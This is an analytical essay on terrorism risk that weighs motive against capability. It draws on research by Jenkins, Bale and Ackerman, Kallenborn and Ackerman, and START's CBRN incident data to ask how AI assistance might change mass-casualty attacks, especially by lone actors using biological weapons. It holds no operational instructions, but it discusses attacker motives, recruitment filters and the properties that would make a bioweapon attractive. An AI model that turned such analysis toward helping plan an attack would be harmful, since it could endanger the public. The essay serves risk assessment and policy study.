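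The argument is useful because it lets us make a rough estimate of motive from how rarely people attack. If each of the more than 8,000 people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" had a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of attempting a simple attack meant to kill hundreds, there would be about 80 attempts a year. Outside war zones, attempts on that scale appear to be much rarer, so either there are fewer such people or they are much less ready to act than assumed. Someone who wants to end civilisation might see no point in killing a few hundred people and wait for a deadlier weapon. But Bostrom's list of motives also includes revenge, hatred and extortion, and people with those motives could get much of what they want from a smaller attack.

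The unused means are good evidence that access to materials is not what holds most attackers back, but they are weaker evidence that hardly anyone wants mass death. Gwern's other possibility, that terrorists are stupid, is a claim about capability, and it could also explain why those means go unused. Someone who wants hundreds of deaths but never thinks of an effective method, or can't stick to a plan, leaves the same record as someone who wants only to frighten people. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because a chatbot can supply ideas and help with planning. The telephoned warnings of the 1970s are better evidence about what attackers want, since incompetence wouldn't lead a bomber to ring ahead.

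Crenshaw's remarks on the worst recent attacks also fit both readings. Neither September 11 nor October 7 required exotic technology. In both, the attackers were willing to kill huge numbers of civilians and did not care about the consequences, and such attacks are presumably rare partly because few groups are willing to do this. But September 11 also required several people to live underground in a strange country for a year without giving away the plot, which few groups could organise even if they wanted to.

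### Terrorism as belonging

In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Gwern argues that terrorists' main aim is company and status. Gwern's reason is that terrorist groups contradict and sabotage themselves so often, and achieve so little, that their stated political goals can't be what drives them.

The political scientist Max Abrahms had made a similar argument in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008). He tested the usual "strategic model", which treats terrorists as rational actors who use violence to achieve political ends, and found that it fitted the actual behavior of terrorist groups badly. He concluded that terrorists are rational people who mainly want close emotional ties with fellow terrorists. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post had described a similar pattern in *Prospects For Nuclear Terrorism*, where he wrote of an unusually strong need to belong and said that for many people, joining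 a group is an attempt to complete an unfinished identity.

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a published reply to Abrahms, Chenoweth and colleagues (2009) welcomed his critique but thought he had overreached. Abrahms had listed seven puzzling habits of terrorist organisations that he said the strategic model can't explain. Chenoweth and colleagues replied that the model can explain them if it takes account of politics inside the group. A leader may do something that looks foolish from outside because it helps hold the organisation together. That seems right, although a model that allows for enough internal politics can explain almost anything.

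Abrahms and Gwern often support the motive view, but not in the same way as Jenkins, who argues that terrorists hold back because mass killing would hurt them politically. If terrorists care more about their comrades than about political results, as the belonging theory holds, political damage shouldn't deter them much, and a close-knit group might drift into an atrocity that ruins its cause. The theory does suggest that most members have no particular need for a high death toll, and that months of solitary laboratory work would have little appeal because it offers none of the company they joined for. It would need a good deal of adjustment to cover lone attackers, who have no comrades, except perhaps online.

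### The trained biologists

The same reasoning applies to people with a scarce skill who don't misuse it, such as the nearly 10,000 people who earn biology doctorates in the United States each year. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answered that most people don't want to do it and are busy with other things.

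American graduates are too few to test Bostrom's rate, so a worldwide count would be more informative. If two million people had comparable training (again an invented figure) and none had attempted a mass killing with it, the record would rule out rates above about one in 670,000 at 95% confidence. Counting the anthrax letters as one case would raise that limit to about one in 420,000. Bostrom's one in a million is below both limits, so neither count would rule it out. A typical biology doctorate doesn't qualify someone to make a weapon, so fewer people have really had the chance, which makes the limit weaker.

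The argument does undermine the cruder belief that expertise is itself the danger and that attacks will rise in step with the number of experts. Many more people have advanced training in biology now than in 2001, yet no later biological attack in the United States has been as deadly as the anthrax letters. But the argument doesn't apply to people without that training, whom Amodei worries about most. Manheim doesn't treat the shortage of willing people as a reason to relax. He said he was unsure how far away a custom-designed pathogen was, and found that very worrying.

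### People with no constituency

In 1977, Jenkins identified the main gap in his own argument that terrorist groups and organised criminals would gain little from a nuclear weapon. Mentally disturbed individuals, whom he called "psychotics", had been behind many known schemes of mass murder, and a few of them might use a nuclear weapon if they somehow got one. He considered them the most likely nuclear terrorists in terms of intent, but the least capable of becoming nuclear terrorists. They would need a huge leap in ability or "an environmental change that made the task much easier to accomplish".

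Amodei's essay describes a change of just that kind, in biology instead of nuclear physics. So on this point the founder of the motive view and a leading defender of the capability view agree: supporters, bargaining and group cohesion restrain organisations but not loners. (Jenkins's language is dated, and mental illness is a poor label for everyone who acts alone.)

The maxim's appeal also comes partly from how people define "terrorist". In *Assessing the Risk of Islamist Terrorists Using Human Vectors*, Bale, Hynes and Reidy (2019) define terrorism as violence involving an attacker, victims and a wider audience that the attacker wants to influence. Under this definition, an attack meant solely to kill many people is mass murder, not terrorism, so terrorists care about who is watching almost by definition. Someone who wants only to kill would not count as a terrorist but could still carry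 out an attack.

Crenshaw observes that many organisations now call on followers anywhere to attack with whatever they have, giving up control over violence in return for being able to act at all. The leaders don't know who will respond, when or how, so any political caution they have won't restrain a stranger who read the appeal online.

Bale and colleagues put motive first but do not find it reassuring. They regard terrorism with CBRN weapons as chiefly a "demand-side" problem, one that depends first on who wants the weapons. They think that only a small subset of violent extremist groups is strongly motivated to use such weapons, and that an even smaller one is also able to. However, they place transnational jihadist networks and apocalyptic cults in the motivated subset. They reject Robin Frost's argument that even al-Qaeda has political and strategic objectives that may hold it back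 from nuclear terrorism. They also point out that a group that wants an audience may choose an unconventional weapon because of the fear it causes.

### When one success could kill millions

Rarity is reassuring for ordinary attacks, because their total harm comes from many small events. It is much less reassuring when one attack could do more harm than all the others combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary terrorism kills 10,000 people a year, and that an attack that would kill ten million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year. Each then causes an average of 10,000 expected deaths a year, but the chance of going 50 years without the large attack is 95%. After 50 years without one, we still couldn't tell whether the danger was as great as that from all other terrorism combined or didn't exist.

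Scarce motives still matter in this calculation. If there were a tenth as many willing people, the chance of the attack and the expected deaths would fall by roughly nine-tenths. But a small chance of attack wouldn't by itself make the risk negligible. Jenkins took this position in 1977, when he called himself a "prudent agnostic". He didn't know whether terrorists would go nuclear, and he thought the consequences might be too serious for society to take the chance. He therefore favoured heavy security and moving slowly on decisions such as whether to use plutonium.

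In *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins later warned that this kind of caution can lead people to see an imagined attack as possible, then probable, then inevitable, then imminent, without learning anything new about terrorists. Older threat analysis began with an enemy's intentions and capabilities, but after September 11 analysts more often began with a weakness, then imagined a terrorist who would exploit it and the worst possible result. Jenkins proposed having analysts plan attacks from the terrorist's side, which tends to make some of the alarming options look unattractive or too difficult.

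Careful analysts disagree widely about the risk of nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller has called fears of it "overwrought", and Jenkins himself came to describe it as a "long-shot possibility". The Harvard scholars Matthew Bunn and Graham Allison consider the danger greater. In the 2005 edition of his book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade "more likely than not". Bale and colleagues criticize Bunn's *Securing the Bomb 2008* for giving only three pages to whether terrorists want nuclear weapons. Anyone who estimates the danger mainly by studying bombs and materials has to assume much about what terrorists intend.

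Mueller's view has fit events better so far, since no such attack had happened by late 2026. If the chance had been 50% per decade, the chance of going 21 years without an attack would have been only about 23%. That outcome is roughly four times as likely if the risk is close to zero, which counts against Allison's estimate but doesn't refute it. It is even weaker evidence against a lower figure such as 5% per decade, which would still be alarming. It also can't show whether lack of motive or lack of capability explains the absence of attacks, since a bomb is extremely hard to get and both sides expect attempts to be rare.

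Experts' opinions don't separate motive from capability either. Arms Control Wonk's *Would they?* (2008) reproduced a slightly tongue-in-cheek chart by Simen Ellingsen, a doctoral student at King's College London, who had plotted authors' views on whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons against their views on whether terrorists could. The two were strongly correlated, though there is no obvious reason they should be, since a group's willingness to kill on a mass scale and the difficulty of building a bomb are separate matters. Some authors may just be more pessimistic than others. Jenkins had suspected as much in 1977, when he compared the debate to theology and said people had to take its positions largely on faith.

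## The view that it depends on which attackers and which tools

Many specialists on terrorism think capability and motive both matter, because a tool changes the threat only if it suits an attacker's aims, beliefs and organisation. An invention that greatly helps one group may therefore be useless to another. Ackerman and Jacome express this idea with the phrase "terrorist-technology dyads", and Gary Ackerman had worked out much of the reasoning earlier with Jeffrey Bale.

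In *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, Bale and Ackerman reviewed the literature on weapons of mass destruction in the summer of 2004. Like Jenkins, they complained that analysts kept inferring intent from capability. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, might be fairly easy to make, but they wanted to know whether it would serve a given group's goals and whether the group's ideology allowed contaminating people indiscriminately.

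In Bale and Ackerman's account, groups tend to choose the weapon last. A group's ideology limits whom and what it may attack. Its purpose in a particular attack and then its abilities narrow the range, and it uses surveillance to find which of the remaining targets are vulnerable. It then picks a weapon that will do the job. Bale and Ackerman admit that real groups skip steps or act on impulse, and that a few start from a fascination with the weapon itself. But if the account is roughly right, a new weapon matters only for attacks that groups couldn't carry out with older weapons, and most groups plan few of those.

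### What a group gains and risks with an unconventional weapon

Bale and Ackerman thought that fewer groups than most people assume would want a CBRN weapon for the obvious reason, which is to kill a lot of people. A group satisfied with dozens or hundreds of deaths can cause them more easily with explosives. A group that wants hundreds of thousands would need a nuclear explosion, a reactor meltdown or a contagious disease, because chemical and radiological weapons couldn't kill that many even in ideal conditions.

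They considered fear a stronger attraction. After the Tokyo sarin attack, 5,510 people went to medical facilities, and about 80% of them showed no symptoms of nerve-agent exposure. The Oklahoma City bombing a month later killed 14 times as many people but produced no similar crowd of "worried well". Past attackers had also used poisons and germs for much narrower purposes, usually to murder particular people. The Rajneesh cult in Oregon spread salmonella to keep other residents from voting in a local election.

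A group that mainly wants fear can get it from a crude weapon, so it gains little from help in making a deadlier one. A contagious disease is an exception, because a group that released one to cause panic could kill far more people than it meant to.

Bale and Ackerman then asked why even crude attacks were so rare, given that almost any competent group could carry one out. They suggested three reasons:

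- Most groups worry about losing the sympathy of supporters at home and abroad.
- Ordinary explosives do more damage than a badly made chemical or biological weapon, and the group already knows how to use them.
- Terrorists share the public's dread of contamination. Someone prepared to die in an explosion may not be prepared to die slowly of a disease.

They feared that all three were weakening. Some newer groups cared less about public opinion, the panic over Tokyo and the anthrax letters had shown the psychological impact such attacks could have, and better scientific education would reduce the dread. AI would probably affect these restraints unequally. By patiently tutoring an attacker, it might make an unconventional weapon work better and calm the person handling it, but it wouldn't make a group's supporters any more tolerant of mass death.

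The threat also depends on how a group is organised. Nationalist groups have reason for restraint because they live among their own people, on land that an enemy can attack in retaliation, and usually want foreign sympathy. Bale and Ackerman thought that Hezbollah and Hamas could be deterred for similar reasons, much as a state can. Hamas's attack in October 2023, which brought a devastating war to Gaza, suggests that holding territory restrains a group less than they supposed, although Hamas used conventional weapons. Bale and Ackerman worried about al-Qaeda, which depended on no particular territory, and about closed sects, because the triggers for their violence often lie in relations between leader and followers and have little to do with outside events.

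Jenkins expected mass killing to split the groups that carried it out, and this happened in Algeria. Members of the Armed Islamic Group were so appalled by its atrocities that they left and founded a rival organisation. But the new group then allied itself with al-Qaeda, so its founders' objection to those atrocities didn't make them moderates.

Some cases are hard to explain this way. Bale and Ackerman struggled to explain why far-left groups in Cold War Europe avoided chemical weapons. These groups wanted to provoke governments into repression, and a chemical attack would probably have done that better than anything else. A general weakness of the matching view is that analysts can use a group's aims, beliefs and organisation to explain almost any choice afterwards, but can predict rather little from them beforehand.

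Bale and Ackerman called CBRN attacks on the United States inevitable, expected most to be crude, and wrote that one or two successful large-scale attacks were "bound to occur eventually". More than twenty years later, no large-scale attack has happened, but their forecast gave no date, so it could still prove right. They also warned that nobody could predict such attacks with scientific certainty, since tiny changes in many factors could produce very different outcomes.

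### How many people an attack takes

The most useful argument in this literature is about group size. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity or civilisation. For individuals, they accept much the same argument as Bostrom, that among so many people at least a handful almost certainly want everyone dead.

But one person would find it much harder to cause that much harm than a group would, and a group's members usually have to share its aim. People join ordinary violent movements out of family loyalty, for love or for excitement. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that any of these motives would lead a recruit to accept the death of everyone on Earth, which leaves ideology to hold such a group together. Very few ideologies call for universal death, though some apocalyptic creeds, extreme forms of environmentalism and a philosophical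 view that puts preventing suffering above all else might. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale, at least in the near to medium term.

Even within this small set, the tool has to suit the attackers' goals. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it would have had no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable.

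The need for a group therefore filters out most people with a world-ending motive, and a tool that let one person do a group's work would remove the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to kill everyone and that the attack needs a team of five. Each must approach ten people to find four helpers, and each person approached has a 20% chance of going to the police. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so only about 107 of the 1,000 would assemble a team without being reported. If a tool replaced the four helpers, all 1,000 would get past this obstacle, about nine times as many, with no change in anyone's motives.

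The real increase could be larger, because a man who believes a voice has told him to end the world may never find four others willing to help. The authorities would also lose a source of warning. The political scientist Ehud Sprinzak, whom Bale and Ackerman quote, thought governments could identify the vast majority of terrorist organisations well in advance. It is hard to be as confident of identifying someone who never recruits, raises money or argues with a colleague.

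Kallenborn and Ackerman allow for this when they briefly mention the "superempowered individual", a person whom technology has made as dangerous as an organisation. Ackerman went a little further in an interview with the University at Albany (Stone 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*). He said that an individual or small group would need extreme leverage to destroy humanity and that AI was one way to get it, but that he wasn't losing sleep over the possibility.

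The argument is strongest for extinction and much weaker for an attack meant to kill thousands, since al-Qaeda found enough people willing to take part in one. A leader can also deceive followers by giving each a harmless-looking task, so they don't all need to want the result. This is presumably why Kallenborn and Ackerman say only that members need a common motive "in most cases".

It also matters what the other members contributed. An AI model might replace members who supplied expert knowledge, but it would only partly replace those who supplied money, labor, transport or the encouragement to keep going. So a tool can give a lone attacker a great deal of uplift and still leave much of the filter in place. Evidence about whether AI can answer a virologist's questions doesn't show how many people an attack still requires.

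### The tools that terrorists take up

In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian give several reasons why most terrorist groups are cautious about technology. If a new type of bomb fails to explode, the group is embarrassed and has wasted scarce resources. Testing the bomb first gives the police more chances to notice. Few members are elite scientists, and the old methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

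Scholars have tried to list what makes a tool attractive to such people. In 2007 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine qualities, whose initials spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable (easy to carry to the target), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin drew up a similar list in her book *Power to the People*. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) summarises her view that violent groups want weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable and effective. They also favour weapons that work in many settings, combine well with other technologies, have symbolic value and can be used in unexpected ways.

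Nobody has validated either list against evidence. A proper test would have to score the tools that terrorists ignored as well as the ones they adopted. The workshop report *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* states that little is known about how terrorists innovate. Four familiar cases can at least show where the lists work and where they fail.

**Dynamite** fits both lists well. Manufacturers sold it for mining and construction, and it was cheap, portable and easy to hide. Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and anarchists later carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. Hammes reports that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that access mattered, although factories also tend to be near the industrial cities where anarchists lived. Instructions spread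 too, and a contributor to the online forum ISSF's roundtable on Cronin's book points to Ann Larabee's research on the openly available handbooks that taught people to use dynamite.

Dynamite clearly made bombings more frequent. It also changed their form, because bombs thrown into an opera house, a church or the French Chamber of Deputies killed bystanders. According to American Heritage's *Terrorism Revisited*, such attacks unnerved the public more than the murder of rulers with daggers and revolvers. Dynamite also gave individuals more power. *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) discusses how far the years from 1878 to 1934 were the classic age of the lone attacker.

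The effect on scale was smaller. The Wall Street bombing of 1920, the deadliest American attack of the period, killed 30 people according to Hammes and 40 according to Stiles (2023) in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*. Stiles adds that no terrorist attack in the United States killed more until Oklahoma City in 1995. Some users also disagreed about how much harm to do. Jensen notes in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* that the Fenians, who fought for Irish independence, were divided over whether to target civilians at all, though their bomb on the London Underground in 1883 injured 70 people.

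The end of the wave is probably better evidence for the matching view than its beginning. In Europe, Hammes writes, regulation reduced the number of bombings, and Stiles adds that Cronin considered police cooperation between countries essential. The United States failed to regulate, and there the bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. So restricting the tool seems to have worked in one place and reducing the motive in the other. (Counts from this period need care. Cronin's 216 American bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934 come to about three a year, while *The New York Times* reported one a month in Chicago alone in 1908.)

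The attacks of 11 September 2001 used old technology. Hijackers had been seizing airliners for decades, and suicide attacks were also well established. Al-Qaeda's innovation was to combine the two. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people in a morning, greatly increasing the scale of terrorism, but such attacks did not become frequent. Nobody has repeated them on that scale, partly because airlines locked their cockpit doors and passengers stopped assuming that hijackers wanted to negotiate.

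The adoption criteria fit the September 11 attacks poorly. Airliners had symbolic weight and an unexpected use, as Cronin's list requires, but they were neither simple nor easy to obtain, and the attackers had to learn to fly. Anyone screening for cheap, easy and reliable weapons would probably have ranked them low. The lists describe what most terrorists choose most of the time, but the deadliest terrorist attack in history was not a typical choice, which seriously limits the lists' use for ruling out a catastrophe.

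**Vehicle ramming** shows the opposite failure. Cars and lorries have met nearly every criterion on both lists for about a century, yet ramming became a common terrorist tactic only in the 2010s, after al-Qaeda and the Islamic State urged their followers to try it. The vehicles hadn't changed, but the idea had spread, along with a type of attacker who had no organisation to supply him with explosives. Ramming made attacks by untrained individuals more frequent and gave them a new form. The deadliest, the 2016 lorry attack in Nice, killed 86 people, comparable to the deadliest mass shootings. So terrorists won't necessarily take up a tool because it is cheap and simple, and the delay before they do can be very long.

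**Drones** have so far mostly helped organised groups fighting an army, and have been less useful to lone attackers. Hammes reports that in 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. Between 2015 and 2017, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to set fire to four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. According to CSIS, Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. Drones gave these groups a new way to strike and made strikes more frequent, but none of these cases was a mass killing of civilians. That could change, since Cronin notes that all the parts for an autonomous killing drone are already on sale.

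No newly available tool in the four cases produced a large and lasting increase in the number of people a typical attack kills, though dynamite came closest. The one great increase in scale came when an unusually determined group used an old tool.

### Generative AI by the same criteria

Terrorism scholars who have applied these criteria to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, group them by what the tool can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what effect it has. On the first, they accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper. They see much less evidence that it leads to new weapons, and they expect that a chemical or biological weapon will still require a lot of skill. When terrorists invent something, they usually do it by finding a new use for an ordinary object. The Provisional IRA, for example, timed its bombs with a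 cheap Swiss timer made to remind motorists when their parking meters would run out.

AI scores best on availability, although less well than people in rich countries might assume. Only 13% of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, had internet access in 2025. A user may also leave evidence for investigators. The scholars are doubtful about AI's effect. Extremist propaganda competes with a flood of other machine-made content, and followers who revere sacred texts may distrust a message written by an algorithm. A model can also seem helpful when it isn't, because it makes up facts, which is dangerous in instructions for handling explosives.

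They conclude that people often overstate the danger. CSIS quotes their complaint that many claims reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Their best historical evidence comes from cyberterrorism. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States, but nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists have been slow to adopt new weapons, although they have quickly taken up new means of communication, from newspapers to livestreaming.

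This is a fair account of ordinary terrorism, but "demonstrated use" is a poor standard for a rare catastrophe, since a few years without one are likely even if the danger is real. The cyber comparison is also imperfect. Terrorists may have neglected cyberattacks because they rarely kill people or produce dramatic pictures, and a deadly disease might suit some terrorists better.

Byman and Subrahmanian similarly expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They think AI will help most with propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine planning, and will make the least skilled attackers modestly more competent. They point out that untrained people often fail because they panic, prepare badly or can't manage the logistics, and that a sophisticated operation also needs trust, money and experience. AI will also strengthen the police and intelligence services.

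Cumulative change can still cause many deaths. Stiles cites an estimate that the AK-47 and its offshoots kill a quarter of a million people a year, few of them in attacks that are widely remembered. If a tool raised the share of would-be attackers who succeed from 20% to 25% (again invented figures), deaths would rise by a quarter even if successful attacks were no deadlier than before.

In the CSIS forecast, Byman and Subrahmanian write that AI may let smaller actors do what once required larger organisations and greater expertise. They present this as one of many gradual changes, but if the argument about group size is right, it would matter most, because it would enable attacks by people whose aims no organisation would share.

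### If a hard weapon became simple and reliable

Both conclusions assume that the most destructive weapons will remain hard to acquire and use. Cronin distinguishes "closed" technological revolutions, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access to a technology, from "open" ones, in which almost anyone can use and adapt it. Nuclear weapons came from a closed revolution and dynamite from an open one. *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a post by the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, puts today's potentially lethal digital technologies in the same class as dynamite. Biology lies somewhere between the two. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe student teams at an annual competition doing work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier, but they also cite experts who think large technical obstacles remain.

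Clarke and Newman's list helps show roughly what would change if AI removed those obstacles. The scores below are judgements, not measurements, and the last column is hypothetical.

| Quality | Gun or vehicle | Contagious biological weapon now | The same weapon, made simple and reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-purpose | Yes | No, because it is hard to aim | No |
| Undetectable | Usually, until the attack | Partly | More so, with less work to hide |
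| Removable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Destructive | Dozens of deaths | Very high in theory | Very high |
| Enjoyable | For some attackers | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reliable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obtainable | In many countries | No | Depends on controls over materials |
| Uncomplicated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe for the user | Until the police arrive | No | Probably not |

The option in the last column would still be unattractive to most groups, because the drawbacks that Amodei concedes (infection, poor targeting and little military glamour) would remain. Most terrorists would therefore probably keep using guns, bombs and vehicles, as forecast, and the number and type of ordinary attacks would probably still change gradually.

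The forecast about deaths doesn't hold. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible won't mind that the weapon is indiscriminate, and may not mind dying. Byman and Subrahmanian make this exception themselves. They say that even the Islamic State wouldn't want to kill large numbers of its own supporters, but that cults and nihilistic individuals have no supporters to lose. If such people exist and the weapon works, one of them could cause more deaths than decades of gradual change in everything else.

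If terrorists are conservative because new weapons are complicated and unreliable, making one simple and reliable would also remove their reason for avoiding it. Bale and Ackerman make a related point, noting that as late as 1400, few observers could have predicted that clumsy, ineffective handguns would replace the composite bow, which had served formidable armies for centuries. Soldiers' long preference for the bow was poor evidence of what they would do once handguns improved. Likewise, terrorists' past neglect of biological weapons is good evidence of how they treat weapons that mostly fail, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat one that worked.

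So in this one case the matching view comes much closer to the capability view. It still predicts who would use the weapon first, and it gives a reason to expect that they would be few. But its supporters can't assume that the weapon will stay difficult, and much of the reassurance in both 2026 assessments depends on that difficulty.

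## How often extremists have sought weapons of mass destruction

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes an updated version of the records used in *CBRN Terrorism*, with the count up from 558 incidents to 593 by January 2025. The records cover 1990 to 2024 and include both plots and attacks by terrorists, insurgents and other ideologically motivated non-state actors. The average of about 17 events a year worldwide looks like good evidence for the motive view, although the total includes chemicals used on battlefields and omits undiscovered plots.

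### How many people ordinary attacks kill

The Global Terrorism Database is the standard count of ordinary terrorism. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, built it from open sources. According to figures Righetti takes from the database, about 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe killed at least one person (5,500 of 21,500), as did about 11% of those in the United States (roughly 300 of 3,000).

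Very deadly terrorist attacks are rare. Based on Stiles's and Bergen's accounts, only three in the United States since 1970 appear to have killed more than 40 people: Oklahoma City, September 11 and the Orlando nightclub shooting. That is about one attack in a thousand, counting September 11 as a single attack and excluding mass shootings with no known political aim.

Righetti takes the low share of deadly attacks as a sign of poor planning, assuming that most attackers mean to kill. Gwern doubts that assumption. The database can't be used to test it, because it records both a bomber who telephoned a warning and a bomber whose device failed as an attack with no deaths. The CBRN records also don't show whether an attack that killed no one was meant to kill.

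### What the CBRN records contain

START also maintains the CBRN database. Righetti used a 2024 version to estimate how often people who tried to get such a weapon succeeded:

| Events | Attempts | Acquisitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals acting alone | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals acting alone with biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

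The "acquisitions" are probably closer to a count of attacks. Binder lists 284 attacks or attempted attacks, 28 of them biological, which is close to Righetti's 263 and 26. Since an attacker normally has to acquire a material before using it, acquisitions should clearly outnumber attacks. An earlier START study, *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), examined 163 groups and individuals whose involvement was reasonably certain. More than 80% had acquired a chemical or biological weapon, and 60% had used one. So acquiring something harmful has probably been easier than the table suggests, at least for those whose plots became public.

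Killing many people with CBRN materials has been much harder. Binder counts 546 known deaths from them in 35 years, or about 16 a year. At least 65 of the 284 attacks (23%) killed someone, so they were about as likely to kill anyone as an ordinary terrorist attack in Europe. Binder prints 31.3%, which doesn't match his own figures. The injury totals are less reliable. Binder's minimum for all attackers is 5,845, but the 2014 study attributed more than 6,000 casualties to Aum Shinrikyo alone.

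A few campaigns account for much of the record. Attacks surged in the early 1990s with Aum Shinrikyo, in 2007 with al-Qaeda in Iraq and from 2014 to 2017 with the Islamic State. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency, often against soldiers. Attacks have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten recorded events. Every attack since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* was last updated on 31 December 2024, so these figures don't cover the past two years, when AI models improved most.

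About 22% of the events involved a biological agent, but only 10% of the attacks did. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison produced by a living thing. Toxins can't spread from person to person.

An older count is smaller still. W. Seth Carus, whose history of biological weapons Righetti cites, found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of those cases they acquired one. The Rajneesh cult made hundreds of people ill with salmonella. Righetti also cites Derrick Tin and colleagues (2022) as saying that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen, which the Rajneesh case shows is wrong if taken literally. Ackerman and Jacome make the safer claim that there is no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack by terrorists with a contagious agent. They also say that there has never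 been an unequivocal attack by a non-state group with a weapon of mass destruction of any kind.

Lone attackers were responsible for only 14% of Binder's events but made up 57% of the perpetrators in the 2014 study. The shares differ partly because an organisation can carry out dozens of attacks while a lone attacker usually carries out one, and partly because the 2014 study included people with ordinary criminal motives, who were its largest group of perpetrators.

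START's separate database of individuals lists 541 people who have used or tried to use CBRN materials since 1932. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had a criminal motive and 21 an unknown one, which leaves 27 who acted for a known ideology in more than ninety years. The database excludes anyone the authorities never identified, but 27 is still a low number. Lone CBRN attackers typically seem to have a private reason to harm others, and studies of terrorist ideology may not reveal much about them.

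### Which groups pursue these weapons

Several researchers have used statistics to look for what distinguishes organisations that pursue CBRN weapons from those that don't. They take a list of violent organisations, note which ones pursued such weapons, and estimate how much each characteristic changes the chance of pursuit when the others are held constant. To estimate the effect of religion, for example, they in effect compare religious and secular groups that are otherwise similar, including in their numbers of members and allies.

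*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) found that organisations were more likely to pursue weapons of mass destruction if they had allies and operated from authoritarian countries with strong links to the outside world. It found no significant relationship between religious ideology and pursuit of these weapons, which contradicted earlier qualitative work. According to START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting*, larger organisations were also more likely to pursue the weapons, and inexperienced organisations were less likely to use them.

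That study compared organisations at a single point in time, so it couldn't show whether they gained allies before or after they became interested in the weapons. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) followed 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012 and used each one's characteristics in one year to predict its CBRN activity in the next. The sample includes an organisation only if it had fought a government and the fighting had caused at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015, *CBRN Activity and Attacks*).

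The 2023 study tested whether CBRN activity was related to an organisation's age, size, ideology, alliances, criminal activities, state sponsorship, control of territory, the number of people it had killed, and conditions in its home country. The predicted chance of CBRN activity was about 25 percentage points higher for organisations with the most allies than for those with the fewest, and about 26 points higher for those from the richest home country than for those from the poorest. With other characteristics held constant, religious ideology had no significant effect, and left-wing ideology raised the chance by less than two points. Size, age and control of territory made no significant difference.

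The findings on alliances have held up better than most of the others:

| Characteristic | 2012 study | 2014 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | More likely to pursue | More likely to pursue or use | More likely to pursue or use |
| Religious ideology | No significant effect | Some effect on pursuing chemical weapons, much less on use | No significant effect |
| Number of people killed | Not tested | More likely to pursue or use | No significant effect |
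| State sponsorship | No significant effect | Less likely to use, if it has any effect | Very slightly more likely, in one of two models |

Allies can supply materials, skills and introductions, which add to a group's capability. They can also supply a justification for breaking a taboo, which relates to motive, so the finding doesn't clearly favour either view. The 2014 study also found that organisations with more rivals were more likely to pursue or use a chemical weapon, perhaps to outdo those rivals.

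The most unusual finding of the 2023 study is that organisations that had attacked a cultural heritage site were more likely to engage in CBRN activity the following year. For an organisation with no allies, the chance was less than 1% if it had not attacked such a site and almost 6% if it had. For one that had attacked a site and had more than ten allies, the chance was nearly 50%. Asal and colleagues suggest that both kinds of attack appeal to groups that want publicity and are willing to break taboos. This is plausible, but only eight organisations in the sample had attacked a heritage site, so the 50% figure could change a great deal if one or two had behaved differently.

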